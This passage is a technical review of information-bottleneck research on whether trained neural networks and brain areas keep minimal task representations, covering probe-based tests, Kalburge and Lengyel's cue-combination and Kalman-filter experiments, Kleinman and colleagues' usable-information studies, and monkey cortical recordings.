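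Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) build on this measure in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*. They call a code sufficient relative to V if decoders in V can predict the label from it as well as from any other code. A minimal code is a sufficient code from which the same decoders can extract as little information as possible about nuisances. As in Achille and Soatto's proof, a nuisance is a variable that, together with the label, determines the input.

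Suppose a single unit has activity Y + 0.001 × N, where Y and N are independent fair bits. A decoder whose weight on this unit can't exceed 10 predicts Y well but gets almost no information about N, because changing N moves its weighted sum by at most 0.01. The representation is nearly minimal relative to such decoders. It is far from minimal relative to decoders with a few hidden units and no limit on their weights, because these can recover N perfectly.

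This definition seems right if V describes the neurons that take the layer as input. For a fixed network, we may know roughly what those neurons can compute. But a layer that is minimal for the current decoder may not be minimal for one attached later, and the guarantee now covers only the nuisances that V can decode instead of every nuisance.

### What an input probe can prove

In practice, the easiest way to look for surplus information is to train a probe to reconstruct the input. Suppose the probe assigns probability q(x|z) to input x after seeing activity z. Its average cross-entropy loss, in bits, is

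L = E[−log₂ q(X|Z)] = H(X|Z) + E[D(p(x|z) ‖ q(x|z))].

The last term measures how far the probe is from the ideal one and is never negative. L is therefore at least H(X|Z), and

I(Z;X) = H(X) − H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − L.

Kolchinsky and colleagues split a classifier's loss on labels in the same way. The bound can refute minimality but can't prove it. In the three-bit example, H(X) is 3 bits and a sufficient code needs 1. If a probe reconstructs the input with a loss of 1 bit, the layer has at least 2 bits of information about the input, so it isn't minimal. If the loss is 3 bits, the bound only shows that the layer has at least 0 bits, which is true of any layer.

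Nikolaou and colleagues compared SIPIT with HardPrompts, an older method that follows gradients to find approximate prompts. On GPT-2 Small, HardPrompts ran for about 6,100 seconds on average and recovered no tokens correctly, while SIPIT recovered all of them. Anyone who had tried only HardPrompts might have concluded that the model had discarded its input. Unlike an ordinary probe, SIPIT has access to the network's weights and can run the network on candidate prompts.

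In Kalburge and Lengyel's functional information bottleneck, the failure of an input probe counts as a sign of minimality, but the probe may fail because it is too simple, as a linear probe is for an exclusive-or code. A larger probe can represent more complicated relations, but it needs more training data, and with too little it may have a higher loss on new inputs than a simple probe. If the loss on new inputs keeps falling as the probe and the training set grow, the failure isn't evidence of minimality yet.

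Training the same probe on a network that copies its input is a useful control. If the probe can't reconstruct the input there, its failure on another network is little evidence that the other network discarded information. But success shows only that the probe can read the input in its easiest form, and a trained layer may hold the same information in a form that is much harder to read.

The probe's loss must be measured on inputs it wasn't trained on. A large probe can memorise which activity goes with which training input, so with 4,096 training inputs it could appear to extract 12 bits even if it had learned nothing else. Chance details of the activity that identify a training input wouldn't help the probe on new inputs.

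The bound also requires H(X), which is known for simulated data but not for photographs. If H(X) is estimated from another model's loss, which is at least H(X), the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on I(Z;X). Realistic reconstructions aren't evidence that the representation kept the details either, because a probe can produce a convincing cow, with grass and sunshine learned from its training data, from a representation that encodes only that the photograph shows a cow.

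### When noise dominates the reconstruction

Even a good probe can mislead if most of the input is noise. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers. A nuisance either raises or lowers all of them by 0.3, with equal probability, and each number also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the 100 numbers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the sign of the nuisance is almost always clear.

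A layer that keeps this average has nearly a full bit of information about the sign. But the sign accounts for only 0.09 of each number's variance of 1.09, so a probe given the sign can reduce its squared error by only about 8 percent. On a plot of reconstruction error, the layer would look almost as if it had discarded the input, although it has kept the nuisance nearly intact.

The noise in the 100 numbers is also irrelevant to the task, so a layer that averages it away has discarded a great deal of irrelevant information, but it may still have kept the nuisance. The same concern applies to Orhan and Ma's tasks, because spike counts vary randomly around their average. A network can lose most of that variation and still keep the contrast or the position of a stimulus.

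Researchers can train the probe to predict either the noise-free average firing rates or a nuisance such as the gain. They can detect smaller surpluses with these targets, but they must know which quantities underlie the input. That requirement removes some of the advantage of testing for minimality rather than for particular nuisances.

Showing convincingly that a layer is minimal requires an upper bound on I(Z;X) as well as a failed probe. If the layer has noise of its own, researchers can calculate a variational upper bound and train an input probe on the same activity. Suppose a sufficient code needs 1 bit. A lower bound of 1.5 bits from the probe would show that the layer isn't minimal. An upper bound of 1.1 bits would show that a sufficient layer has at most 0.1 bits of surplus information, whatever decoder is used. If the probe gives a lower bound of 0.8 bits and the variational upper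 bound is 6 bits, the layer could be minimal or could contain up to 5 bits of irrelevant information, and researchers would need a better probe or a better choice of q to tell which.

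## The functional information bottleneck test and its results

Kalburge and Lengyel's functional information bottleneck test avoids calculating I(Z;X), the number of bits a hidden layer Z carries about the input X. It trains probes on the layer and compares their losses with the losses on two reference layers, one that copies the input and one that encodes only the posterior. The comparison shows whether the trained layer keeps about as much of the input as a copy does.

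Kalburge and Lengyel's December 2025 preprint applies the test to three of Orhan and Ma's tasks: cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering. Orhan and Ma had taken near-optimal answers and a reusable hidden layer as signs that ordinary training produces probabilistic inference. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks also gave near-optimal answers, but their hidden layers mostly re-encoded the input.

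### Three probes and two reference layers

The test needs a task for which one can calculate the exact posterior for every input. The experimenter trains a network on the task, freezes its weights, and then trains three probes on the hidden activity.

1. A nonlinear posterior probe outputs a probability for each of many possible stimulus values. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D[p(S|x) ‖ q(S|z)] between the true posterior and the probe's output. A low loss indicates that the layer is sufficient.
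2. A linear posterior probe has the same target and the same loss but no hidden layer. If it does as well as the nonlinear probe, the posterior is easy to read.
3. A nonlinear input probe tries to reconstruct the input. A high loss counts as a sign that the layer has discarded input information.

The experimenter plots the posterior probe's loss against the input probe's loss at many stages of training to get a trajectory. The plot resembles Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's plot for the compression phase, except that its axes show losses instead of estimated bits.

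The copying network marks one corner of the plot, since both probes do well on it. The other reference is a probabilistic population code, a scheme in which the logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. Kalburge and Lengyel construct it without any training. They take the true log posterior ρ at many stimulus values, choose a matrix A of Gaussian tuning curves, and solve

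Az + b = ρ

for the activity z by least squares. Because z depends on the input only through the posterior, two inputs with the same posterior get the same activity. The posterior probe does well on this layer and the input probe does badly. The layer has as many units as the trained network it is compared with, which also shows how little the number of units says about the information in a layer. In cue combination, 200 units may carry only two independent numbers.

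Two horizontal lines serve as baselines for the posterior loss. One is the loss from always answering with the prior. The other is the loss of a "mean oracle", which is always given the centre of the posterior but uses a fixed width. A layer must have a lower loss than the mean oracle before one can credit it with tracking uncertainty from trial to trial.

### The networks

The networks for cue combination and coordinate transformation followed Orhan and Ma's design, with two populations of 50 Poisson neurons, gains from 0.25 to 1.25, and 200 hidden ReLU units. Training the copying network changed only its output weights.

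Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks under three conditions. One training set contained every combination of gains, and the other two tested interpolation and extrapolation. According to *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks*, the 2025 conference abstract on the same project, the interpolation networks trained on gains of 0.25 and 1.25 and the extrapolation networks on 0.25 and 0.5. Both were then tested on the remaining values. The two gains add up to at most 1 in extrapolation training but reach 2.5 in the test, so a network may receive two and a half times as many spikes as in any training condition. Orhan and Ma's restricted training used only the pairs (0.25, 0.25) and (1.25, 1.25), which cover the ends of the test range.

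Kalman filtering needed a different design because the input arrives over time. Each trial was a sequence of noisy measurements, one per time step. The network had 13 gated recurrent units, which learn how much of their previous activity to keep. The copying network stored the latest 13 measurements. Kalburge and Lengyel chose 13 because a Kalman filter using only 13 measurements matched the full filter to within a mean squared error of 10⁻⁹.

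Reconstructing the whole sequence at every step would make little sense, so the test used five input probes. One reconstructed the latest measurement, and the others reconstructed those from 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps earlier. The older measurements are hard to reconstruct even from an ideal filter's estimate. Suppose a filter moves its estimate halfway toward each new measurement. The latest measurement then has a weight of 50 percent in the estimate, the one before it 25 percent, and the one from seven steps earlier only 0.4 percent. Any network that does the task is therefore expected to lose some information about old measurements, and the comparison with the posterior-only code shows how much it could have lost.

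### What the probes found

Kalburge and Lengyel report the probe losses only as plots, so the comparisons are qualitative. The table summarises the networks at the end of training, excluding the extrapolation condition.

| Task | Nonlinear posterior probe | Input probe | Linear posterior probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | good | about as good as on the copying network | about as good as the nonlinear probe, on both reference layers too |
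| Coordinate transformation | good | about as good as on the copying network | better than on the copying network, worse than on the posterior-only code |
| Kalman filtering | clearly worse than on either reference | poorer for older measurements, but still much better than on the posterior-only code | no consistent improvement |

The results for cue combination and coordinate transformation are more secure. The networks fail the minimality test because input probes succeeded, and a probe can't reconstruct new inputs from information that a layer lacks. A larger probe could only have found more input information. The abstract reports the same conclusion using input probes with two hidden layers of 300 units, one more hidden layer than the static-task probes in the preprint.

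The recurrent networks discarded part of their input, mostly older measurements. For measurements seven steps back, they seem to match the posterior-only code, but Kalburge and Lengyel warn that large differences in what the layers retain are hard to see on the logarithmic axis. More surprisingly, both losses moved the wrong way during training, as the posterior became harder to decode and the input became easier. The networks still estimated the signal accurately.

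They then cut the recurrent layer to 5 units. Five measurements are too few to reconstruct the full posterior, so copying would no longer be enough, and they expected the limit to push networks toward a compact summary. The smaller networks still performed well, but decoding uncertainty from them worked no better than decoding it from a copying network. This is good evidence that a small layer is not enough to produce a minimal code. It is weaker evidence about how much the layer could hold, because a unit with continuous activity can in principle combine several measurements in one value.

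The linear probe tests for what Kalburge and Lengyel call a weak probabilistic representation, which may keep other input features as long as the posterior is linearly readable. In cue combination, the probe can't distinguish the candidates, because the log posterior is already linear in the spike counts. In coordinate transformation, the trained networks do better than the copying network, but this doesn't show that training did part of the inference. The gap between their linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks. The advantage over copying may come from passing the counts through 200 ReLU units with random weights, which already makes some nonlinear functions of the input easier to read.

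### Extrapolation and starting weights

Static networks compressed their input substantially only under extrapolation, and in doing so they lost information they needed. This was clearest in cue combination, where the posterior was easy to decode at first. As training continued, the layer gradually lost input information, and the posterior loss rose to about the level of the mean oracle. The network could still estimate the stimulus, but the layer no longer distinguished confident trials from uncertain ones. With an input probe alone, this change would have looked like progress toward minimality.

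According to the abstract, the networks don't generalise well to new gains, whereas the preprint describes mild degradation and answers that still resemble the optimal ones. The two statements are about different measurements. The abstract compares the posterior loss with the mean oracle, which the networks didn't consistently beat, while the preprint describes the networks' estimates. A network can estimate a stimulus well at a new gain without encoding how reliable the estimate is. The gains used to train the posterior probe also matter. If the probe is trained only on low gains, it has to extrapolate too, and the failure may come from the probe rather than the layer.

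The abstract also compares networks whose starting weights were drawn from normal distributions with variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Networks with small starting weights usually have to build structured features during training (the "rich" regime). With large starting weights, a network can often solve the task while its hidden layer changes little (the "lazy" regime). If near-copying were only a side effect of large random weights, it should have disappeared with small ones.

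In the coordinate transformation task, networks with small starting weights compressed the input early in training, but the compression soon disappeared as the posterior became easier to decode. No network followed the sequence Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described, in which a network first fits the labels and then compresses. The abstract used a simpler test of readability, in which a linear and a nonlinear probe each decoded only the variance of the posterior. By this measure, networks with large starting weights became somewhat more linear, while those with small ones didn't consistently improve on the copying network. The rich regime (small starting weights), where one would expect more structured representations, thus gave the less readable code.

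### What a minimal code keeps in cue combination

For cue combination one can work out exactly what a layer could have discarded. Let rᵢ be the combined spike count of the two neurons, one from each population, that prefer the value φᵢ. Both have the tuning curve

fᵢ(S) = exp(−(S − φᵢ)²/2σ²),

and the curves cover the range densely and evenly, so the gains drop out of the posterior, as before. Under a flat prior, its logarithm is Σᵢ rᵢ log fᵢ(S) plus a constant. Let T = Σᵢ rᵢ be the total spike count and M = Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ the sum of the preferred values, counted once per spike. Substituting the Gaussian curves and completing the square turns the logarithm into

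−(T/2σ²)(S − M/T)² + constant.

With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean M/T and variance σ²/T. If the prior is flat only over a limited range, the posterior is the same curve cut off at the ends of the range, so T and M still determine all of it. Orhan and Ma calculated the mean of this truncated posterior numerically because M/T is a poor approximation when there are few spikes.

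A minimal code must merge all inputs with the same T and M. For example, one spike from a neuron that prefers −1 and one from a neuron that prefers 1 give T = 2 and M = 0. Two spikes from a neuron that prefers 0 give the same values and therefore the same posterior. A copying layer represents the two cases differently, although the difference carries no information about the stimulus.

A minimal code, by contrast, keeps some information about the gain. Suppose each population produces 20 spikes on average at a gain of 1. When both gains are 0.25, T is 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. When both are 1.25, T is 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A code that keeps T therefore almost always reveals which of these conditions produced the input, even though both gains are independent of S. The abstract describes the gain as a nuisance that the network has to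 marginalise out, or average over. Averaging removes the gains from the formula for the posterior, but they still affect T.

Requiring a layer to carry no information about the gain would therefore rule out every sufficient code for this task. A fairer requirement, consistent with source invariance, is that the layer should not reveal which population had the higher gain. T and M carry no information about this because they pool the two populations. A probe trained to detect it would give a more specific result than reconstructing all 100 counts, and a minimal code should score zero.

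### A summing layer also fails

The best-known neural model of cue combination would not pass the test either. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains how the model works. If two cues are independent given the stimulus, the correct way to combine them is to multiply their likelihood functions, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms. Under suitable conditions, the log likelihood is linear in the spike counts, so an output layer can represent the combined likelihood just by adding the two populations' activity, neuron by neuron or with suitable weights.

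With two populations of 50 neurons, this output layer has 50 sums. The sums don't preserve which population each spike came from, so the layer is more compressed than a copy. It is sufficient but not minimal, because it still separates spikes at −1 and 1 from two spikes at 0, and in general it keeps 50 counts when two numbers would be enough.

The posterior-only code in the test belongs to the same theory, but it is a stricter standard than the summing network because Kalburge and Lengyel calculate it directly from the posterior. A network can therefore fail to match it and still do what the theory counts as optimal inference. The trained networks also seem to have compressed less than the summing network, judging from plots that place them beside the copying network. Adding a summing layer as a third reference would show whether a trained network had at least stopped keeping the cues apart.

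### Two sufficient statistics or four

Kalburge and Lengyel also trained cue-combination networks with 200, 100, 50, 25, 12 and 6 hidden units. They argued that if hidden layers could form probabilistic representations on their own, shrinking them should do little harm until they had only as many units as there are sufficient statistics, which they give as four. But the smaller networks performed considerably worse and carried less information about uncertainty.

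Under the conditions above, cue combination has only two sufficient statistics, T and M. A different task in Orhan and Ma, causal inference, requires four, because the network needs T and M for each population separately to decide whether two measurements have the same source. Those four values are also sufficient for cue combination, but they are not minimal, because only the sums of T and M across populations matter.

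Even under weaker assumptions, the code needs fewer than four numbers. If the two populations have tuning curves of different widths, dividing each population's contribution by its own σ² before adding again leaves two sums. If the tuning curves cover the range unevenly, as they might near its ends, the gains no longer drop out, and the code needs three numbers: each population's total count and one combined M.

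The miscount doesn't affect the main results, which compare trained layers with references constructed independently of it. A bigger problem for the small-network experiment is that the output unit is linear. A hidden layer could hold T and M in two units, but no weighted sum of T and M gives the estimate M/T. To approximate the division, a network needs many units of the form

[aT + bM + c]₊,

where the brackets mean that a negative result becomes zero and a, b and c differ between units. Networks with 6 or 12 units may perform badly because they can't approximate the division well enough, even if they have found the right statistics.

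The same formula makes the result for large networks more informative, because it shows that a minimal, nearly optimal solution was available and training didn't find it. A unit of this form gives every input neuron the weight a + bφᵢ, whichever population the neuron belongs to, and a ReLU network could learn such weights. With 200 units, the networks could have approximated the division closely while encoding only T and M.

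### One hidden layer cannot be minimal in coordinate transformation

In coordinate transformation the target is the sum of two stimuli, each with its own population. With flat priors and the same tuning as before, the variances add:

variance = σ²(1/T₁ + 1/T₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are the two spike counts. Counts of 10 and 40 give 0.125σ². So do 40 and 10, and so do 16 and 16. If the estimates of the two stimuli are also the same in all three cases, the posteriors are identical and a minimal code has to give all three the same activity.

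A ReLU unit can't do this unless it ignores the counts. Suppose the average preferred value is zero in both populations in all three cases. The unit's input then depends only on a weighted sum aT₁ + bT₂ (plus a constant), so 10a + 40b, 40a + 10b and 16a + 16b must all be equal. The first two are equal only if a = b, which makes them 50a and the third 32a, so both weights must be zero. The only exception is a unit that outputs zero in all three cases, and units that output zero whenever this matters can't carry the posterior.

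A network with a single hidden layer therefore cannot be strictly minimal, however you train it. The posterior-only code doesn't have this limitation, because Kalburge and Lengyel compute it from the finished posterior. A deeper network could compute the two estimates and the variance first and then encode the posterior, so probing its later layers would be a fairer test on this task.

The restriction doesn't explain why the trained networks kept so much detail about the input. A single hidden layer could still depend only on T and M for each population. Those four numbers determine the posterior, and with enough units they also allow a good estimate. Such a layer would have dropped most of the detail in the 100 counts. Its input loss would then have been well above the copying network's, but the trained networks' loss was not.

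### Checking the reference lines

The mean oracle needs a fixed variance, and an appendix to the preprint derives the best choice. It states that the aim is to minimise the average of D[pᵢ ‖ qᵢ], where pᵢ is the true posterior on trial i, with variance σᵢ², and qᵢ has the same mean but a fixed variance v. For normal distributions this divergence is

½[σᵢ²/v − 1 + ln(v/σᵢ²)].

The appendix instead has v/σᵢ² + ln(σᵢ²/v), which belongs to the reverse divergence, D[qᵢ ‖ pᵢ]. Minimising the reverse divergence gives the appendix's answer, the harmonic mean of the variances, N/Σᵢ(1/σᵢ²), whereas minimising the stated divergence gives the ordinary average, Σᵢσᵢ²/N.

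Suppose the spike count is 50 on half of the trials and 10 on the other half, giving posterior variances of 1 and 5. The ordinary average of the variances is 3, and their harmonic mean is about 1.67.

| Fixed variance | Average loss, measured as for the posterior probe (bits) |
|---|---|
| 3 (ordinary mean) | 0.21 |
| 1.67 (harmonic mean) | 0.37 |

If the line in the plots uses the harmonic mean together with the probe's own loss, it is too high. A layer could then beat it without encoding anything about trial-to-trial uncertainty. The error favours the networks, so correcting it would not rescue those that failed to beat the line. It would change the description of the extrapolation networks, however. If they ended on a line that is too high, they did worse than a true mean oracle, and the posterior probe had lost more than the changes in width. (If the line shows the reverse divergence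 instead, its height can be nearly right. In this two-variance example, the lowest possible value happens to be the same for both.)

The derivation of the reference posterior for Kalman filtering also has a questionable step. The noise level is unknown to the network, so the correct posterior comes from running one filter for each possible noise level and averaging their results, weighted by how well each level fits the measurements. As printed, the preprint's derivation replaces the belief about the signal at a particular noise level with the belief averaged over all levels, which can be very different. If the signal has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the first measurement is 2, the estimate should be 1 when the noise variance is 1 but only 0.2 when it is 9. Starting both filters from the same average at the next step discards this dependence of the estimate on the noise level.

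If the simulations follow the printed equations, the target is an approximation, and a network could score lower for encoding the exact posterior. This can't explain the recurrent networks' whole shortfall, because the probe on the copying network had the same target and did better, but it makes their distance from the ideal harder to interpret.

### What the input axis measures

The input probe for the static tasks predicts a positive number for each neuron, and its loss treats this number as the mean of a Poisson distribution from which the spike count was drawn. This is a natural choice for spike counts, but the loss can be above zero even when no uncertainty about the count remains. If a neuron is certain to have fired exactly one spike, the best prediction is a mean of 1. A Poisson distribution with that mean gives one spike a probability of only 37 percent, so the loss is 1.44 bits.

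The effect makes layers look more alike on the plot than they are. For a neuron that fires 0.5 spikes on average, a layer that reveals only this average leaves about 1.34 bits of uncertainty about the spike count, and a layer that copies the count leaves none. The best possible Poisson losses for these layers are 1.34 and 0.61 bits respectively, so the plot would show a difference of 0.73 bits, although the real difference is 1.34 bits. The axis is still suitable for ranking layers, which is how Kalburge and Lengyel use it, but a trained layer's position doesn't show how much surplus information it has.

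### The conditions for wider use

Kalburge and Lengyel gave the nonlinear probes high capacity so that the results would depend as little as possible on the probe's design. They leave a systematic comparison of probe sizes to future work, but suggest that if only very large probes can reconstruct the input, ordinary circuits may be invariant to that information in practice. This would weaken their conclusion about their own networks, since a layer that fails the test with a large probe might pass with one the size of a realistic next stage. Plotting input loss against probe size would let readers judge both cases.

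The simplicity of the tasks also matters for the linear probes. Echeveste and Lengyel give two conditions for the likelihood to remain linearly readable when nuisances vary. Changes in a nuisance must scale the mean and variance of the responses together, and changes in the stimulus must shift the pattern of activity without altering its shape. For Poisson neurons, gain satisfies the first condition. With a more realistic mixture of nuisances, such as the phase of a pattern or the identity of an object, linear readability can easily disappear. A network that does real inference on such inputs would need more computation than in cue combination, and a linear probe could distinguish its representation from a copy of the input.

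Moving to such inputs is difficult because the test requires the true posterior. For images, Kalburge and Lengyel propose tasks based on a Gaussian scale mixture, a statistical model that describes an image patch as a combination of features multiplied by a shared contrast. They also want to find out what would make minimal codes emerge, and list network width and depth, the loss function, dropout and added noise as candidates. They plan to test convolutional networks and transformers next.

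The researchers acknowledge that brain recordings are harder to test, because experimenters rarely know the exact input to a circuit, the form of its code or the posterior it should represent. Recordings also usually cover only some of the neurons in an area. An input probe might therefore fail because the missing information is in unrecorded cells, which would make the area look more selective than it is.

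## Whether training makes networks and brains discard irrelevant information

Kalburge and Lengyel's networks gave nearly optimal answers while keeping most of their input. Other researchers have found networks that lose almost all trace of an irrelevant variable, although nothing in the training objective required them to. Whether this happens depends on details such as the learning rate, the starting weights and the wiring between layers. The conclusion also depends on how thoroughly researchers checked, and most studies that report lost information checked only one or two variables.

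### Colour in small networks

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, trained small networks on a simplified version of the checkerboard task. The network receives the board's main colour and the colours of the left and right targets, and must output the direction of the matching target. Colour on its own carries no information about direction, so it is a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, even though the network needs it to work out the direction. Once a layer encodes the direction, later layers no longer need the colour.

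The smallest network had five layers with 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 ReLU units. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with no explicit penalty on the weights. At each epoch, the researchers trained separate decoders to predict colour and direction from each layer. They used the decoders' losses on new examples to calculate usable information, which is at most 1 bit for each variable.

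After training, the last layer had 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about colour. Earlier layers still had colour information, which decreased with depth. A plot of the last layer's three units showed the same pattern, with left and right trials far apart and red and green trials overlapping. A larger network, with layers of 100, 20, 20 and 20 units, gave similar results with 10 colours and 10 directions, and with 20 of each. In these versions, the last layer had almost no usable colour information at any point in training, so it never gained colour information and then lost it.

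The result depended on the starting weights. Kleinman and colleagues trained the networks for 20 epochs to report colour, then switched them to reporting direction. Colour information dropped after the switch but stayed well above zero. In the two-colour network, red and green trials merged for one reach direction but remained separate for the other. Longer pretraining on colour left more colour information in the network and made the network less accurate on new examples. Large models usually start from weights trained on another task, so in this respect they resemble the pretrained networks more than the randomly initialised ones.

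### Image classes that the answer doesn't need

The same team then trained a ResNet on photographs from CIFAR-10, which numbers its ten image classes from 0 to 9. The network had to output only whether an image's class number was even (aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships) or odd (cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks). The class holds log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information and the answer needs only 1 of them, so a layer can have up to 2.32 bits about the class that are irrelevant to the task.

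Early in training, the last hidden layer gained more usable information about the class than the answer itself contains, although the network never received the class labels. This makes sense because frogs and ships have little in common, so the easiest way to group them is probably to recognise each class first. Around epoch 100, this surplus disappeared. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed that networks learn and then compress in this way, but their binned estimates were poor evidence for it.

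Training removed the irrelevant information only at some batch sizes and learning rates. The batch size is the number of examples used for each update of the weights, and the learning rate sets the size of the update.

| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Did the surplus disappear? | Final validation accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.1 | yes | about 96 |
| 128 | 0.075 | yes | 96.5 |
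| 128 | 0.05 | yes | 96.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | no | 95.8 |
| 128 | 0.001 | no | 92 |
| 64 | 0.1 | yes | not stated |
| 256 or more | 0.1 | no | lower than with small batches |

Kleinman and colleagues attribute the loss of irrelevant information to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which is greater with small batches and large updates, but their CIFAR-10 experiments don't isolate its effect. The runs also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore also makes the shrinking ten times weaker. Larger batches reduce the shrinking per epoch, because the network makes about 390 updates per epoch with batches of 128 but only about 50 with batches of 1,024. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest checkerboard network discarded colour information without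 it, but it may account for some of the pattern in the table.

The timing also complicates the explanation. The learning rate fell by 3 percent per epoch, so a run that began at 0.1 had reached about 0.005 by epoch 100. That is below the starting rate of the 0.01 run, which never lost its surplus. If large updates matter, they must act well before the surplus disappears.

Results were less clear for other networks and data sets. An all-convolutional network trained on the same even-or-odd task discarded much but not all of the surplus information. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups of related classes, a ResNet trained to identify the group ended up nearly minimal but showed no clear rise and fall. Training it to identify the class for the first 20 epochs produced the rise and fall, and raised its accuracy on the groups from 83.5 to 85.6 percent. Pretraining on colour, by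 contrast, had harmed the checkerboard networks. The difference may be that an image's class determines its group, whereas colour alone gives no information about direction.

All these figures are lower bounds on the mutual information. The decoder for the image networks had two hidden layers (200 and 100 units) and received about 7,500 examples. The networks were deterministic, so class information may have survived in differences too small for this decoder to use. That would fit Goldfeld and colleagues' finding that training draws together the representations of inputs with the same label. The experiments are good evidence that class information became much harder to use, but weaker evidence that it was lost.

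### A direct penalty on information

Achille and Soatto tested a related question, whether forcing a network to hold less information makes it less sensitive to nuisances. They did this by penalising the information that the weights contain about the training data:

loss = H(Y|X,w) + β I(w;D),

where w stands for the weights, D for the training set and H for the usual cross-entropy loss. In practice they multiplied the weights by random noise and let training determine how much noise the network could tolerate. A higher β favours more noise.

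Noisy weights produce noisy activity, which limits what a layer can carry about its input. For a single linear layer with uncorrelated inputs, Achille and Soatto prove that this information, plus a term for how much the units depend on one another, is roughly

g(α) = −½ log₂(1 − e^(−α)) bits per unit,

where α measures the noise. At α = 0.01, where the noise typically changes a weight by about 10 percent, g is 3.3 bits. At α = 1, where the noise is typically larger than the weight itself, g is 0.33 bits.

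For the first experiment, they added ten small squares at random positions to each MNIST digit, covering at most 160 of the 784 pixels. Because the researchers generated the squares, they knew the exact nuisance in every image and could estimate I(Z;N). They trained a second network, called a discriminator, on pairs of a square pattern and a representation, to classify whether the representation came from an image with that pattern or from one with random squares. If D is the probability the discriminator assigns to random squares, the average of log₂[(1 − D)/D] over matching pairs estimates I(Z;N). A discriminator that can only guess has D = ½, which gives zero bits.

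The estimate of I(Z;N) fell as the information in the weights fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Their theoretical upper bound follows the same trend, but it is too loose to check the estimated values. The bound is at least 1.44 bits per unit, and the layer they tested has 9,408 units, so the total exceeds the 6,272 bits in an uncompressed MNIST image.

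In the second experiment, a network learned to identify 40 attributes in face photographs from the CelebA data set, such as whether a person is smiling, and a separate generator learned to produce faces from the network's internal representation. With a small β, the generated images closely resembled the originals, including their backgrounds. As β increased, the faces kept the original hair colour, sex and expression, but the generator produced new backgrounds and hairstyles. The layer lost this detail even though it holds 6,144 numbers, twice as many as the image.

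These pictures could be stronger evidence than a failed input probe. Part of the generator's objective rewards images to which the network gives the same representation as the original. If two faces with different backgrounds really have the same representation, it can't contain the background. But Achille and Soatto reduced the weight of this part of the objective to keep training stable, so the match may be loose. The lost hairstyles are also a warning sign, because a sufficient representation should have kept straight hair, wavy hair and a fringe, which are among CelebA's attributes.

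Both experiments support the theorem's prediction that removing information from a representation, while keeping what is needed for the answer, makes it less sensitive to nuisances. They don't show that ordinary training removes irrelevant information, because the researchers added the noise and the penalty themselves.

### Recordings from prefrontal and premotor cortex

Kleinman and colleagues compared recordings from two brain areas in monkeys doing the checkerboard task, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps work out the decision, and the dorsal premotor cortex, which is more directly involved in the movement. The prefrontal data contain 2,819 units (single neurons or small groups of them) from one monkey, and the premotor data contain 996 units from two.

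For each recording session, the researchers trained a decoder on activity from 300 milliseconds before the movement began to 100 milliseconds after. Target configuration is the side the red target was on. Each variable has two equally likely values, so chance accuracy is 50 percent and the maximum information is 1 bit.

| Measure | Area | Direction | Target configuration | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
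| Decoding accuracy (percent) | prefrontal | 86 | 59 | 57 |
| | premotor | 88 | 52 | 51 |
| Usable information (bits) | prefrontal | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | premotor | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Sessions above the threshold (percent) | prefrontal | 100 | 78 | 54 |
| | premotor | 98 | 26 | 19 |

Direction was about equally easy to decode from both areas, but colour and target configuration were significantly harder to decode from premotor cortex. The averages in bits include only sessions with significant decoding, a choice that one reviewer called "fishy". But leaving out sessions with little or no colour information should raise the averages, so it can't explain why the premotor figure is so low.

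The last two rows of the table make it hard to call the premotor code strictly minimal. A session passed the threshold if its accuracy was above the 99th percentile of 100 shuffles of its data. About 1 percent of sessions should pass by chance, or perhaps 2 percent with so few shuffles, but 26 percent passed for target configuration and 19 percent for colour. Some premotor sites may carry a weak colour signal. Or a monkey may have tended to reach left when it chose red, so a decoder could have predicted the colour from the direction.

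Each session also covered only 2 to 49 units, and decoding accuracy can rise with more. Suppose a decoder identifies the colour with 51 percent accuracy from 25 units. If other neurons carried equally weak but independent evidence, 2,500 of them would allow about 60 percent accuracy and 250,000 about 99 percent. Real neurons share some of their noise, so accuracy would probably level off sooner. Still, the brain areas that receive input from premotor cortex have access to far more than 49 neurons, so 51 percent accuracy in a small sample doesn't show that the colour is unavailable to them.

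eLife, the journal that published the study, described the evidence for an information bottleneck as incomplete in its first assessment of Kleinman and colleagues' manuscript, and suggested presenting the work as a network modelling study. After the revision in May 2025, the editors still considered the evidence for this interpretation incomplete, although they found many of the analyses solid. One reviewer objected that the study uses the bottleneck only as an intuition, since no part of the analysis applies the formal method. The same reviewer added that researchers already knew that motor areas lose sensory information, so calling their code minimal and sufficient adds little.

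Kleinman and colleagues replied that the loss of colour information wasn't inevitable, because InfoMax predicts that premotor cortex would keep it. This fairly answers the claim that the result is trivial, and the data are evidence against InfoMax in this area. But the editors' verdict seems right, because the recordings show much less colour information in the later area without showing that what remains is the minimum the task requires.

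### Which wiring removes colour

The three-area recurrent network that the team proposed as a mechanism gives a much cleaner result. From the first area to the third, usable information about colour falls from 0.79 bits to less than 0.01, and about target configuration from 0.92 bits to less than 0.01, while information about direction rises from 0.81 to 0.97 bits. Most of the loss happens in the connections between areas, which preferentially pass on information about direction over colour.

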